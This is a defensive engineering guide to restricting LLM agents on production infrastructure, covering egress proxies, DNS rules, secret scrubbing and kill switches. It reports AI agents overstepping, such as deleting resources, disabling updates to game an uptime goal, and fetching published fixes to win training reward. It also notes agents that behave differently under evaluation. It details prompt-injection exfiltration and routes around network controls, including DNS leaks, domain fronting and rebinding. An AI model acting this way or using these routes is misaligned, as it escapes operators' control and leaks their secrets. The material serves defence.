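# Egress restriction, secret scrubbing and kill-switch drills for LLM agents in production

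## What an agent on live infrastructure can do, and where it can be limited

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then selects the next step. Some companies give agents access to production (the servers, databases and cloud accounts their customers depend on) so the agents can diagnose faults or apply fixes with little supervision.

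An agent on live infrastructure can send data out over the network, expose passwords it comes across to the company that hosts the model, and keep making changes after its owner wants it to stop. Engineers have a control for each problem. Egress restriction limits where the agent's outbound traffic can go. Secret scrubbing removes passwords and keys from text before the model receives it. A kill switch halts the agent, and staff rehearse using it in drills.

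### The agent loop

For example, an online retailer has set up an agent to investigate outages. The shop runs on Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers (isolated packages of running software) over a group of machines called a cluster. The agent has its own container in that cluster. It can read logs, run kubectl (the command-line tool for inspecting and changing a Kubernetes cluster), call the cloud provider's API, and post to the engineers' chat channel. The model runs on an outside provider's servers. Software in the agent's container, called the harness, connects the model to these tools.

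One night the checkout page starts to fail, and an alert sets the agent going.

1. The harness assembles the context: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools, and the alert. It sends all of this to the model provider.
2. The model returns text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, here a kubectl command to fetch the last 200 log lines of the checkout service. Nothing has happened in the cluster yet.
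3. The harness reads the request and runs the command, using the credentials that the retailer gave the agent.
4. The command returns its tool output, the 200 lines. Among them are an error message with a database password in it and some text that a customer typed into an address field.
5. The harness adds those lines to the context and calls the model again. The model may request another command, ask for a restart of the service, or write up its findings for the chat channel.

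*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same cycle in four steps. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state, and it repeats these steps until it reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses to continue.

The harness carries out every action the model requests, so the model never touches the cluster directly. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the accumulated context with each one. The database password therefore leaves the company on the fifth step and again on every later call while those log lines stay in the context.

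### Three places to put a control

A rule on the container's network connection applies to every program in the container, including the harness, kubectl and any script that the model writes and the harness runs. The outage agent needs to reach the log store and the Kubernetes API server inside the cluster, and the cloud API, the model provider and the chat service outside it. The retailer would put these five destinations on an allowlist and block all other connections, a policy called default deny. The allowlist does not restrict what the agent sends to those five destinations.

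Before the harness makes its next call to the model, software can search the tool output for secrets and replace each with a placeholder. Secrets are values such as passwords, API keys and tokens that grant access to whoever holds them. A destination rule cannot keep them from reaching the model provider, because the provider has to be on the allowlist. Scrubbing does not stop a script in the container from reading the same password and using it without the model ever receiving it.

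An operator can also revoke the agent's authority to continue. The agent's loop runs only while the harness keeps calling the model provider and getting responses, and its actions succeed only while its credentials work. The operator can cut off any of these. A kill switch does so in a way that prevents further side effects, such as a deleted volume or a restarted service, whatever the model outputs. It needs several layers, because ending the harness process may not stop a cloud operation the agent has already started.

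### Outsiders and overstepping

If the outage agent deletes a storage volume that it should have left alone, an outsider may have manipulated it, or it may have acted without outside influence.

The outsider uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the agent reads, which the model then follows as if its operator had given them. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He attributes the problem to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. In the retailer's case, whatever a customer types in the address field can end up in the log, and from there in the model's context. A customer can therefore inject instructions without a password or an account on the cluster.

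An agent can overstep without any outside influence. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid reboots. This meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose, a pattern known as specification gaming. The example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies.

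*AI agents behaving badly real world cautionary tales*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a disputed incident on live infrastructure. According to a press report, an engineer at Amazon Web Services let an agent try to resolve an issue on its own in December 2025, and its intervention disrupted a cost-exploration system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that any developer tool or manual action could have produced the same fault. Even if Amazon is right, the incident still supports placing limits outside the model, since permissions are one of those limits.

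CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers in a UK government-backed assessment in July 2026 identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed supply-chain attack on an open-source project. The count comes from evaluations, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*.

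Which defences work depends partly on whether the cause is injection or overstepping. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions may catch some injections, but it can't catch overstepping, which involves no hostile text. An allowlist is a good obstacle to an outsider trying to send data to their own server, but a weaker one to an agent that does damage through connections its owner approved. Revoking the agent's credentials works the same way in both cases.

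### Why the limits belong outside the model

An agent that investigates outages has to read logs, and logs contain text from untrusted sources. The retailer can't keep that text from the agent without also withholding the logs it needs, which is one reason to use controls outside the agent.

Prompt injection is related to SQL injection, in which an attacker supplies data that a database executes as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing data and commands separately, but no equivalent exists for a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C as saying that an LLM is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far", where a token is a word or part of one. The operator's instructions and the customer's address reach the model as one run of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to favour the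 instructions but does not guarantee it. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports David C's conclusion that developers should design systems assuming that an attacker may succeed in confusing the model.

The remaining premise is that the agent holds real authority. When the harness runs a command, the cluster checks the agent's credentials, not the reason for the request. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe, for example, an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

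Together, these premises mean that some run will eventually pair a harmful request with working credentials. The network, the text filter and the permissions then determine how much damage it can do. Dehghantanha likewise concludes that operators should treat the model as an untrusted code generator and assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Overstepping doesn't even require untrusted text, only some probability of a harmful request and the authority to carry it out.

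Model providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and disregard planted instructions, and operators can write explicit prohibitions into the system prompt. A serious objection to allowlists and approval steps is that, if those measures already prevent nearly all bad behaviour, the added controls may do more harm than good, particularly during an outage, when a blocked connection can delay the repair. The NCSC partly agrees. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it regards built-in safeguards as a baseline level of protection but warns that attackers may bypass them.

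The reply is that safeguards of this kind lower a rate and do not set a limit. Some invented numbers make the point. Let the outage agent run 50 investigations a day, or 18,250 a year, and let one in 10,000 go badly wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one bad run in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^18,250 ≈ 84%.

Safeguards ten times better would bring this down to about 17%, which is well worth having. But a bad run could still do just as much damage, such as deleting every volume in the account if the agent's credentials allow it.

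Real conditions may also be worse than the formula suggests. It assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker can keep rewording an injection until one version works. A low rate in testing also does not guarantee a low rate in production, since ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

Controls outside the agent can also fail. A network rule limits an agent only if it is configured correctly and the agent cannot get around it, and the NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls that confine them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes recent tests that give this warning some support. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra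 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result is still a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly.

### What the cyber agencies ask for

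The Australian centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK first published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August, after the government-backed tests. Formal NCSC guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. An outage agent that can restart production services fits poorly with that advice. One that only reads logs and proposes a repair to an engineer fits better, although the logs may be sensitive. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports a similar view from the NCSC's later work on automated cyber defence, that the lowest-risk actions to automate are often those that advise a human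 instead of changing a system.

ASD's ACSC and its partners list network egress with system resets and the deletion of critical records as an action serious enough to warrant human approval. Requiring approval for all egress would be unworkable for the outage agent, which sends traffic to its model provider at every turn. The NCSC's interim advice is more usable. By Turner's account, it recommends denying access by default and permitting only the connections the agent requires. Where the agent needs the internet and an allowlist gives too little control, a proxy (an intermediary server that relays traffic) can hold communications that fall outside agreed boundaries until a person approves them. The NCSC also grades network restriction on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network and a locally hosted model. The outage agent cannot reach the strictest level while an outside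 provider hosts its model.

Both documents call for a distinct identity for each agent, the fewest permissions the task allows, and short-lived credentials. The joint guidance adds that systems should check authorisation at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. It also says that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. The NCSC counts API keys, SSH keys, OAuth grants (delegated access to an account) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage. It suggests having a proxy add credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them.

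Secret scrubbing gets less attention. The joint guidance calls for security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including during tool calls and model inference, and for data loss prevention suited to agents. It does not explicitly mention removing secrets from tool output.

The six agencies want operators to be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, and want agents to stop and consult a human when a situation is uncertain. Only the interruption is strictly a kill switch, because stopping when uncertain can depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. The agencies also tell organisations to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent, but don't specify how quickly a stop should take effect.

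The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may take more than ending the agent's process, so it also advises controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication with the model. For the outage agent, the network rule would therefore also serve as part of the kill switch. Blocking the model provider would end the agent's loop at its next call to the model, though a kubectl command already under way would still finish.

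## Restricting what the agent's container can reach over the network

Suppose the outage agent is checking whether the checkout database has run out of disk space. The model requests the disk's details, and the harness runs a command that queries the cloud provider's API at compute.cloud.example (all hostnames in this example are invented). The request goes through four stages, and the control at each stage has different information available.

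| Stage | What the command does | What a control can read | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Asks a resolver, a server of the Domain Name System (DNS), for the IP address of compute.cloud.example | The name, and which container asked | Whether to answer |
| Connection | Opens a connection to that address | Both addresses, the port and the protocol | Whether to let the connection through |
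| Encryption handshake | Agrees keys with the server under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic | Usually the hostname, which the client sends unencrypted | Whether to let the handshake finish |
| HTTP request | Sends the method GET and the path /v1/projects/shop/disks/checkout-db | Method, path, headers and body, if the control can decrypt them | Whether to forward this request |

An agent's requests to view a disk's details and to delete the disk go to the same address, port and hostname, so only a control that can read the HTTP request can allow one and block the other.

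### Default deny with one way out

Kubernetes lets a container connect to anything until someone writes a policy for it. The retailer can reverse that default with Cilium, open-source networking software for Kubernetes clusters. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, a container goes into default deny for outbound traffic as soon as any rule with an egress section applies to it.

Cilium's example of a policy that blocks all egress contains one empty egress rule, but in Kubernetes' own policy format the same rule permits all egress. An engineer who copies it from Cilium to Kubernetes allows all the traffic they meant to block, and gets no error message. Some clusters also run network software that doesn't enforce Kubernetes policies. The retailer should therefore test the policy by attempting forbidden connections from inside the container.

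The agent still needs to reach its five destinations. The retailer can permit a single connection, to an egress proxy that the agent cannot change, instead of opening a route to each destination. The proxy then controls which destinations the agent can reach. Anthropic uses this design for the sandbox around shell commands in Claude Code, its coding agent. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The socket connects to a proxy outside the sandbox.

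Most command-line tools find the proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. A script can ignore those variables, so the restriction depends on the container having no other route out. According to Anthropic, most database drivers and plain ssh ignore the variables, and so cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as HTTP/3 and ping, cannot leave either. This is inconvenient, but it means that a tool the operators overlooked fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy.

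Network policies usually select containers by label. The outage agent has access to kubectl, so if its credentials let it create containers, change labels or edit policies, it could end up running code that the policy does not cover. The retailer should leave those permissions out of the agent's role. It can also apply default deny to the agent's whole namespace (a named section of the cluster), which covers new containers there whatever their labels.

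### Rules by IP address and by hostname

The oldest kind of firewall rule lists IP addresses. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* notes that the addresses of cloud services can change frequently, so these rules work poorly for them. If the retailer permits today's address for the cloud API, the agent may lose its connection tomorrow, perhaps during an outage. The retailer could permit the provider's whole published range instead, but an attacker can rent a server in that range. Cilium recommends address rules only as a last resort.

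A hostname rule follows the changes automatically. Cilium applies one in four steps:

1. The container looks up compute.cloud.example, and Cilium intercepts the resolver's reply.
2. Cilium compares the name with the names in the container's policy.
3. If the name matches, Cilium adds the addresses in the reply to a list of permitted addresses for that container.
4. The container connects, and Cilium lets the connection through because its destination is on the list.

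Cilium removes addresses when the lifetime stated in the DNS reply runs out, and by default it keeps at most 50 per name for each container. It does not remove an address that a connection is still using. In Cilium's demonstration, a container under a policy that allowed api.github.com reached that host, but a request to support.github.com timed out after five seconds. When a wider hostname rule was limited to port 443, encrypted requests succeeded and an unencrypted request on port 80 failed.

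However, Cilium still compares addresses when the container connects. Large hosting networks serve many unrelated sites from the same address, so allowing one site can also allow the others. The Cilium project acknowledges that its hostname rules share all the limits of address rules. An egress proxy handles this better because the client sends it the hostname for each connection.

The same allowlist entry can match different hosts in different products. In Cilium, the pattern \*.github.com covers gist.github.com but not github.com. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a plain hostname matches only itself, but in the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent it also matches every subdomain. An engineer who copies a list of plain hostnames from Codex to Copilot therefore also allows all their subdomains.

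Wildcards are riskiest on domains where anyone can open an account. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, tells customers to allow the exact host where its agents upload screenshots and logs, and not to replace the first part of the hostname with a wildcard. The wildcard would let the agent reach every storage bucket in that Amazon region, including any that an attacker owns.

### Restricting the resolver

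Cilium's sample policies restrict connections but permit every DNS lookup. According to Cilium's documentation, the lookup and the connection are separate requests, and blocking the connection does not undo the earlier lookup. If a resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The name in the query can contain information, so an agent with an unrestricted resolver can send data out even when the firewall blocks every connection.

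To close this gap, the resolver should answer only for permitted names and refuse all others without forwarding them. The container must also have no access to other resolvers. In Cilium, the retailer would replace the match-all name pattern with the list it uses for connections. If Cilium stops running on the container's machine, lookups under its policy also stop, so this control fails closed.

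An egress proxy can do DNS lookups for the container, using the hostnames that commands pass to it. The proxy must check each hostname against the allowlist before looking it up. Otherwise, the DNS query leaves the network even if the proxy then refuses the connection. Anthropic describes Claude Code's proxy as checking the allowlist first.

### Addresses that a list of names can miss

The owner of a permitted domain name can point it at any IP address, including one inside the retailer's network. A program can also connect to an IP address without looking up a domain name. Several kinds of IP address therefore need explicit rules.

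Many Linux firewalls keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6. If an engineer sets default deny only for IPv4 and the cluster also gives its containers IPv6 addresses, the agent can send unfiltered traffic over IPv6. IPv6 entries are also easy to misread, because a colon can separate either two parts of the address or the address from the port. Claude Code blocks every possible meaning of an ambiguous entry in a deny list and never permits more than the user wrote in an allowlist.

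Cloud providers run a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, where a virtual machine can look up its own configuration. The service often also supplies temporary credentials for the machine's role, which may have wider permissions than the agent's, so the container should have no route to the service.

The machine that hosts the container also runs services, including the one Kubernetes uses to manage the containers on it. The standard Kubernetes policy format exempts traffic between a container and its host, so a default-deny policy in that format may not block the container's access to these services. Cilium treats the host and the Kubernetes API server as separate categories that a policy must name. By default, its IP-range rules don't match machines in the cluster, so a rule that permits an API server there by IP range has no effect.

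A proxy can also block permitted hostnames that resolve to internal addresses. Claude Code's proxy blocks a hostname that resolves only to the local machine or to link-local addresses, a range that includes the usual metadata address, but it allows a permitted hostname that resolves to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network proxy also blocks private addresses by default, even when the hostname is on the allowlist. With that default, the outage agent couldn't reach its own log store until the retailer added an exception.

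The address behind a name can change between the check and the connection, a problem known as DNS rebinding. Codex blocks names whose lookup fails or times out, but OpenAI says its check reduces the risk without eliminating it. A proxy prevents rebinding by connecting to the address it checked, without a second lookup. OpenAI also recommends controls at a lower layer when hostile DNS is a concern. For the retailer, this means giving the proxy its own network policy, because the proxy makes the outside connections and the agent's policy does not cover it.

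Address rules don't cover services that listen on Unix sockets. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket effectively grants access to the host. The retailer should leave such sockets out of the agent's container.

### Proxies that read the hostname and proxies that decrypt

A proxy can get the hostname in two ways. A client configured to use the proxy sends it a request to connect to compute.cloud.example, then encrypts everything that follows. If the client isn't configured to use the proxy and the network diverts its traffic there, the proxy has to read the hostname from the TLS handshake.

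Encrypted Client Hello, an extension to TLS, encrypts that hostname. The handshake then shows only a public name that many of a hosting company's customers share. If the public name is not on the allowlist, default deny blocks every connection that uses it, including connections to permitted services. If it is on the allowlist, the proxy cannot determine which customer's site the client is connecting to. Clients normally get the keys for Encrypted Client Hello from DNS, so if the resolver withholds those records, ordinary clients send the hostname unencrypted.

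Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the client supplies, and does not decrypt traffic by default. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could therefore reach hosts outside the allowlist by domain fronting, in which the unencrypted hostname differs from the one in the encrypted request. A decrypting proxy prevents this by refusing requests in which the two names differ.

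To decrypt the request, the proxy takes the server's place in the handshake. It presents its own certificate for compute.cloud.example, signed by a private certificate authority that the retailer created and the container trusts. It reads the request, checks it against the policy and sends it to the real API over a second encrypted connection. The proxy must verify the API's certificate on that connection, because the client no longer can.

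| | Hostname-only proxy | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Can permit reading a disk but not deleting it | No | Yes, if the API uses different methods or paths |
| When it decides | Once per connection | At every request |
| Set-up in the container | Proxy settings | Proxy settings and a private authority's certificate |
| Logins that use a client certificate | Work normally | Fail unless the proxy exempts them or holds the certificate |
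| What an intruder in the proxy could read | Destinations, times and amounts of data | All of that, plus the contents and any credentials in them |

Setting up the certificates takes more work than the table shows. Java, Node.js and some Python libraries keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so a certificate installed for one tool may not be trusted by another. Some programs accept only a specific certificate and will reject the proxy's. The authority's private key also needs strong protection, because anyone who obtains it can impersonate any website to the containers that trust the authority. The retailer should install the authority's certificate only in the agent's container.

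Everything the agent sends goes through the decrypting proxy in readable form, including the log lines with the database password that the harness sends to the model provider. The proxy's own log should therefore record the host, method, path and decision, but omit the bodies and the query string, where some services put access tokens.

Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its built-in proxy decrypt traffic, but only to replace placeholder credentials with real ones, not to filter content. A customer who wants to inspect traffic has to run a separate proxy. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic that goes through the separate proxy, so that proxy has to enforce all of those rules itself.

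Decryption is probably worth the trouble for the outage agent, because the agent has only five destinations and one of them can delete the company's disks. A rule based on the HTTP method doesn't replace removing the delete permission from the agent's credentials. It also doesn't work everywhere, because some cloud APIs use POST for both reading and deleting and name the operation in the request body.

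### A policy for the outage agent

In the retailer's policy, the cluster enforces the rules for the container, and the proxy enforces the rules for individual requests. An asterisk stands for one part of a path, between two slashes.

```
CONTAINER outage-agent
  allow  the egress proxy, one TCP port
  deny   everything else, on IPv4 and IPv6, including DNS

EGRESS PROXY   (decrypts; the first matching rule decides)
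  1  deny   any name or address that leads to the local machine,
            a metadata service, or a cluster machine other than
            the Kubernetes API server
  2  allow  GET         logs.shop.example      /query
  3  allow  GET         kube.shop.example      /api  and  /apis
  4  allow  GET         kube.shop.example      /api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods

and below it  /*  and  /*/log
  5  allow  GET, PATCH  kube.shop.example      /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/

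shop/deployments/checkout
  6  allow  GET         compute.cloud.example  /v1/projects/shop/disks/*
  7  allow  POST        model.example          /v1/messages
  8  allow  POST        chat.example           /channels/outages/messages
  9  deny   everything else; return the reason and log the request
```

The container doesn't need DNS because its settings contain the proxy's address. Rule 3 lets kubectl fetch the list of resource types it needs before running other commands. Rule 4 covers the pods (groups of one or more containers) in the shop's namespace, and their logs. It doesn't permit every GET request under the namespace's path, because a request that begins as a GET can start a command session inside a container. No rule permits requests to the part of the API that returns stored secrets.

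Rule 5 is the weakest. When kubectl restarts a service, it sends a PATCH request that adds a timestamp to the service's configuration. A PATCH that replaces the program the service runs could have the same method and path, so the rule would allow it too, and the new program would have the checkout service's network access instead of the agent's. The retailer could have the cluster reject any change except the timestamp. Alternatively, it could stop allowing PATCH requests and let an engineer do the restart, which would also fit the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

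The proxy and the destination server must interpret a path the same way. If the proxy checks the raw text but the server decodes special characters first, the server may act on a different path from the one the proxy approved. The proxy should decode and simplify the path, match the result, and forward that same result.

Because the container has no other route, the agent loses all network access if the proxy crashes. The system fails closed, but the retailer loses its outage agent, possibly during an outage. The retailer should run at least two copies of the proxy, none of which should depend on the services that the agent investigates.

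Rules 7 and 8 limit where the agent can send a message, but the agent still chooses the contents. The next section covers what the agent can send to permitted destinations.

### Building the allowlist from logged traffic

Few engineers could write that policy from memory, because software libraries make connections their users don't know about. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains for Codex may take some trial and error. The retailer can reduce the guesswork by recording the agent's traffic before enforcing the rules.

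During the recording, the proxy lets most requests through, so the agent has more network access than it ever will again. The retailer should use a copy of the system with no customer data and with credentials that work nowhere else. It should also block metadata services and the host's services from the start, since no amount of logged traffic would justify opening them. Engineers then give the agent past outages to investigate and sort the log by host, method and path. The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

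| Requests in 150 investigations | Request | Decision |
|---:|---|---|
| 4,310 | POST to the model provider | Allow this path |
| 2,904 | GET for pod logs | Allow in the shop namespace |
| 212 | GET for disk details | Allow |
| 150 | POST to a software maker's usage-statistics service | Deny, and switch the statistics off |
| 31 | GET for stored secrets in the cluster | Deny, because engineers can diagnose the same faults without them |
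| 9 | GET to 169.254.169.254, blocked | Keep blocked; a cloud library was looking for credentials |

How often a destination appears in the log is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the allowlist. The statistics service appears in every investigation, although the agent doesn't need it. If a planted instruction affected the agent during the recording, the log will also contain the attacker's server. Each allowlist entry therefore needs a review date and an engineer who can say what the entry is for.

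A short recording also misses destinations that are rarely needed. If a fraction *p* of investigations needs a certain destination, the chance that *n* independent investigations never contact it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a destination that 2% of investigations need, the chance is 36% after 50 investigations and about 5% after 150. Some needs arise on a schedule or after a failure, such as renewing a certificate or switching to a backup region. Engineers should trigger those events deliberately, because recording additional ordinary investigations won't reveal those needs.

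Next, the retailer writes the rules and runs them in audit mode, in which the proxy logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. Once several days pass without a legitimate request in that log, the retailer can start enforcing the rules. New refusals will still appear, and engineers need a quick way to see them. Codex can export its network proxy's allow and deny decisions to a company's logging system, according to OpenAI. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run coding agents as automated jobs behind a firewall that logs all network activity, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

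### Per-sandbox policies in Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy with most of these features. The researchers trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents, on tasks that included repairing software. Although some system privileges were removed, the agents had administrator access inside their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there, so the researchers enforced the network rules outside the sandboxes, in the proxy and in a Kubernetes network policy.

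The training rewarded a correct answer even if an agent had found it online. In one audit, agents working on a set of coding tasks downloaded the original project or its published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers couldn't always disconnect the sandboxes from the network, because some tasks required downloading packages or models.

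Each sandbox has its own policy, an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. After these come ready-made rules for common package registries, then a default that denies everything else. The order matters for tasks in the Go programming language. Go's public package server also distributes later versions of the project that the agent has to repair, so allowing the whole server would expose the solution, and blocking it would stop ordinary downloads. The researchers therefore put deny rules for the project and its copies ahead of the ready-made rules for Go.

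The proxy decrypts the traffic and checks every request. When it refuses one, it immediately returns an HTTP 403 error with the reason. In Cilium's demonstration, by contrast, the blocked command waited five seconds and reported only a timeout. An agent investigating an outage can't tell from a timeout whether a firewall rule or a network fault stopped its request, so it might start investigating the wrong problem. The proxy's immediate 403 avoids this confusion, but its message should describe only the blocked request, not what else the policy permits.

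A sandbox's policy can also change while the sandbox is running. Preparation takes place under one policy, and the system switches to a tighter one before the agent's first command. The switch finishes only when the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one, including those still waiting for a reply. Many firewalls check a connection only when it opens, so without this step an old connection could stay open after the new policy forbids it. The retailer would need to change the policy and close connections in the same way if its kill switch cut the agent's network access.

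The 24 sessions ran in training sandboxes, where the reward favoured finding the answer by any available route, so they do not predict how often a production agent would misuse its network access. The account of the proxy describes its design but gives no count of the attempts it stopped. The case for path rules doesn't depend on those figures, because one host can serve both a package the agent needs and a file it should not have, and a hostname rule can only allow or block both.

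### Default network settings in three coding agents

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all have network controls, but their defaults differ widely. The table lists the defaults each company documents.

| Product | Default network access for the agent's commands | What happens when a user changes or enables it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | No sandbox, so no network limit from it | With the sandbox on, the allowlist starts empty and new hosts usually need approval |
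| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other domains on Anthropic's list | The user can select a different access level |
| Codex on the user's machine | None | Access is unrestricted unless the user also turns on the network proxy |
| Codex in the cloud | None once the agent starts; set-up scripts have full access | The user can limit access by domain and by HTTP method |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources | Administrators can add domains or paths, or turn the firewall off |

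Codex has the strictest default of the agents that run on a user's machine, but users can easily undo it by accident. Codex has one setting for network access and another for the proxy that filters it. OpenAI explains that a user who turns on only network access gets unrestricted outbound access. Turning on only the proxy does nothing, because the network stays off.

In the cloud version, users can restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read data without changing it. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data out in its URL. OpenAI's preset list of domains for common software packages includes broad ones such as github.com, google.com and azure.com. That list is far too wide for an agent that needs only five destinations, though it may suit a developer who downloads packages often.

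Claude Code's local sandbox needs several changes before a company could rely on it in production. By default, it fails open: if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a second model reviews the rerun first, or it proceeds without review. Anthropic provides settings that make Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable, disable these reruns, and block unlisted hosts without prompting the user. An administrator can enforce all of these settings centrally.

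Copilot's firewall and the recommended list are both on by default. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the address and the command responsible, which helps an administrator decide whether to add the address to the list. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to control the firewall for a whole organisation (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, a repository's administrator can still turn the firewall off unless the organisation prevents it.

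The Claude Code and Copilot controls also cover only part of the harness, the software around the model. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to its web-fetching tool or to local MCP servers (programs that give the model extra tools). Copilot's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. The retailer should treat a product's own filter as an extra layer and put the entire harness, including all its tools, inside the container that the cluster restricts.

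## What leaves through permitted destinations: measurements and incidents

An allowlist restricts where data may go, but not which data goes there or why. Rule 8 in the retailer's policy permits a POST to the outages channel. The outage agent uses this permission to report that the checkout database is full, but it could just as easily post the database password. The proxy would forward both messages because they have the same host, method and path.

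A permitted destination can leak data if the agent chooses some part of the request and the wrong person can read what arrives. The agent nearly always chooses something, since even a GET request for disk details contains a disk name, and rule 6 allows invented names as well as real ones. Destinations differ much more in who can read what arrives. Only the retailer and its cloud provider can read the cloud API's logs, but anyone can read a public page on a code host. The retailer should therefore note beside each allowlist entry who can read what the agent writes there.

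### A code host, a package mirror and the model provider

GitHub serves a company's private repositories and a stranger's public ones from the same hostname, so a hostname rule permits both. A path rule can confine the agent to one repository, but if that repository is public, anything the agent posts there is public too. Microsoft ran into this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Its engineers concluded that allowlists were not enough, because a thief would often send a stolen credential to places the agent has to reach, such as GitHub, Azure and the package registries.

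A package mirror is a server inside the company that supplies copies of public software packages, so that containers don't have to contact the public registries. Many mirrors fetch a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it. Such a mirror has the internet access the container lacks, and it passes on the package name the agent chose, so data can leave through a destination that looks read-only. If several agents share the mirror, one agent's requests may also leave traces that the others can read.

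The model provider receives any password in the log lines, even without an attacker or a mistake by the model. The provider also serves all its customers from the same hostname and path. If a script in the container used another customer's API key, the data would go to that customer's account, and rule 7 would permit the request. The proxy can prevent this by discarding any key in the request and adding the retailer's own.

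Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, so the retailer's allowlist can't block the requests those tools send. The retailer should switch such tools off in its account or have the proxy refuse any model call that requests them.

### Measuring leaks from network traffic

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a planted instruction makes an agent send out a secret. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and automatically previewed any web address in a user's message. The researchers put an invented secret in the model's context and always made the same request, to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled.

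They varied where on the page the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The researchers counted a leak when a request arrived at their server, regardless of what the agent told the user. Requests arrived in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. No requests arrived in the 120 control runs with ordinary pages.

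Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. In the paper's detailed results, data arrived in 238 of 240 runs when sent in a single request and in 185 of 240 when sent in fragments. Splitting also makes inspection harder, because a filter that checks one request at a time never receives the whole secret.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the version that placed the instruction in the page body and used direct delivery and a single request. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

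| Defence | Model attempted to send | Data arrived |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
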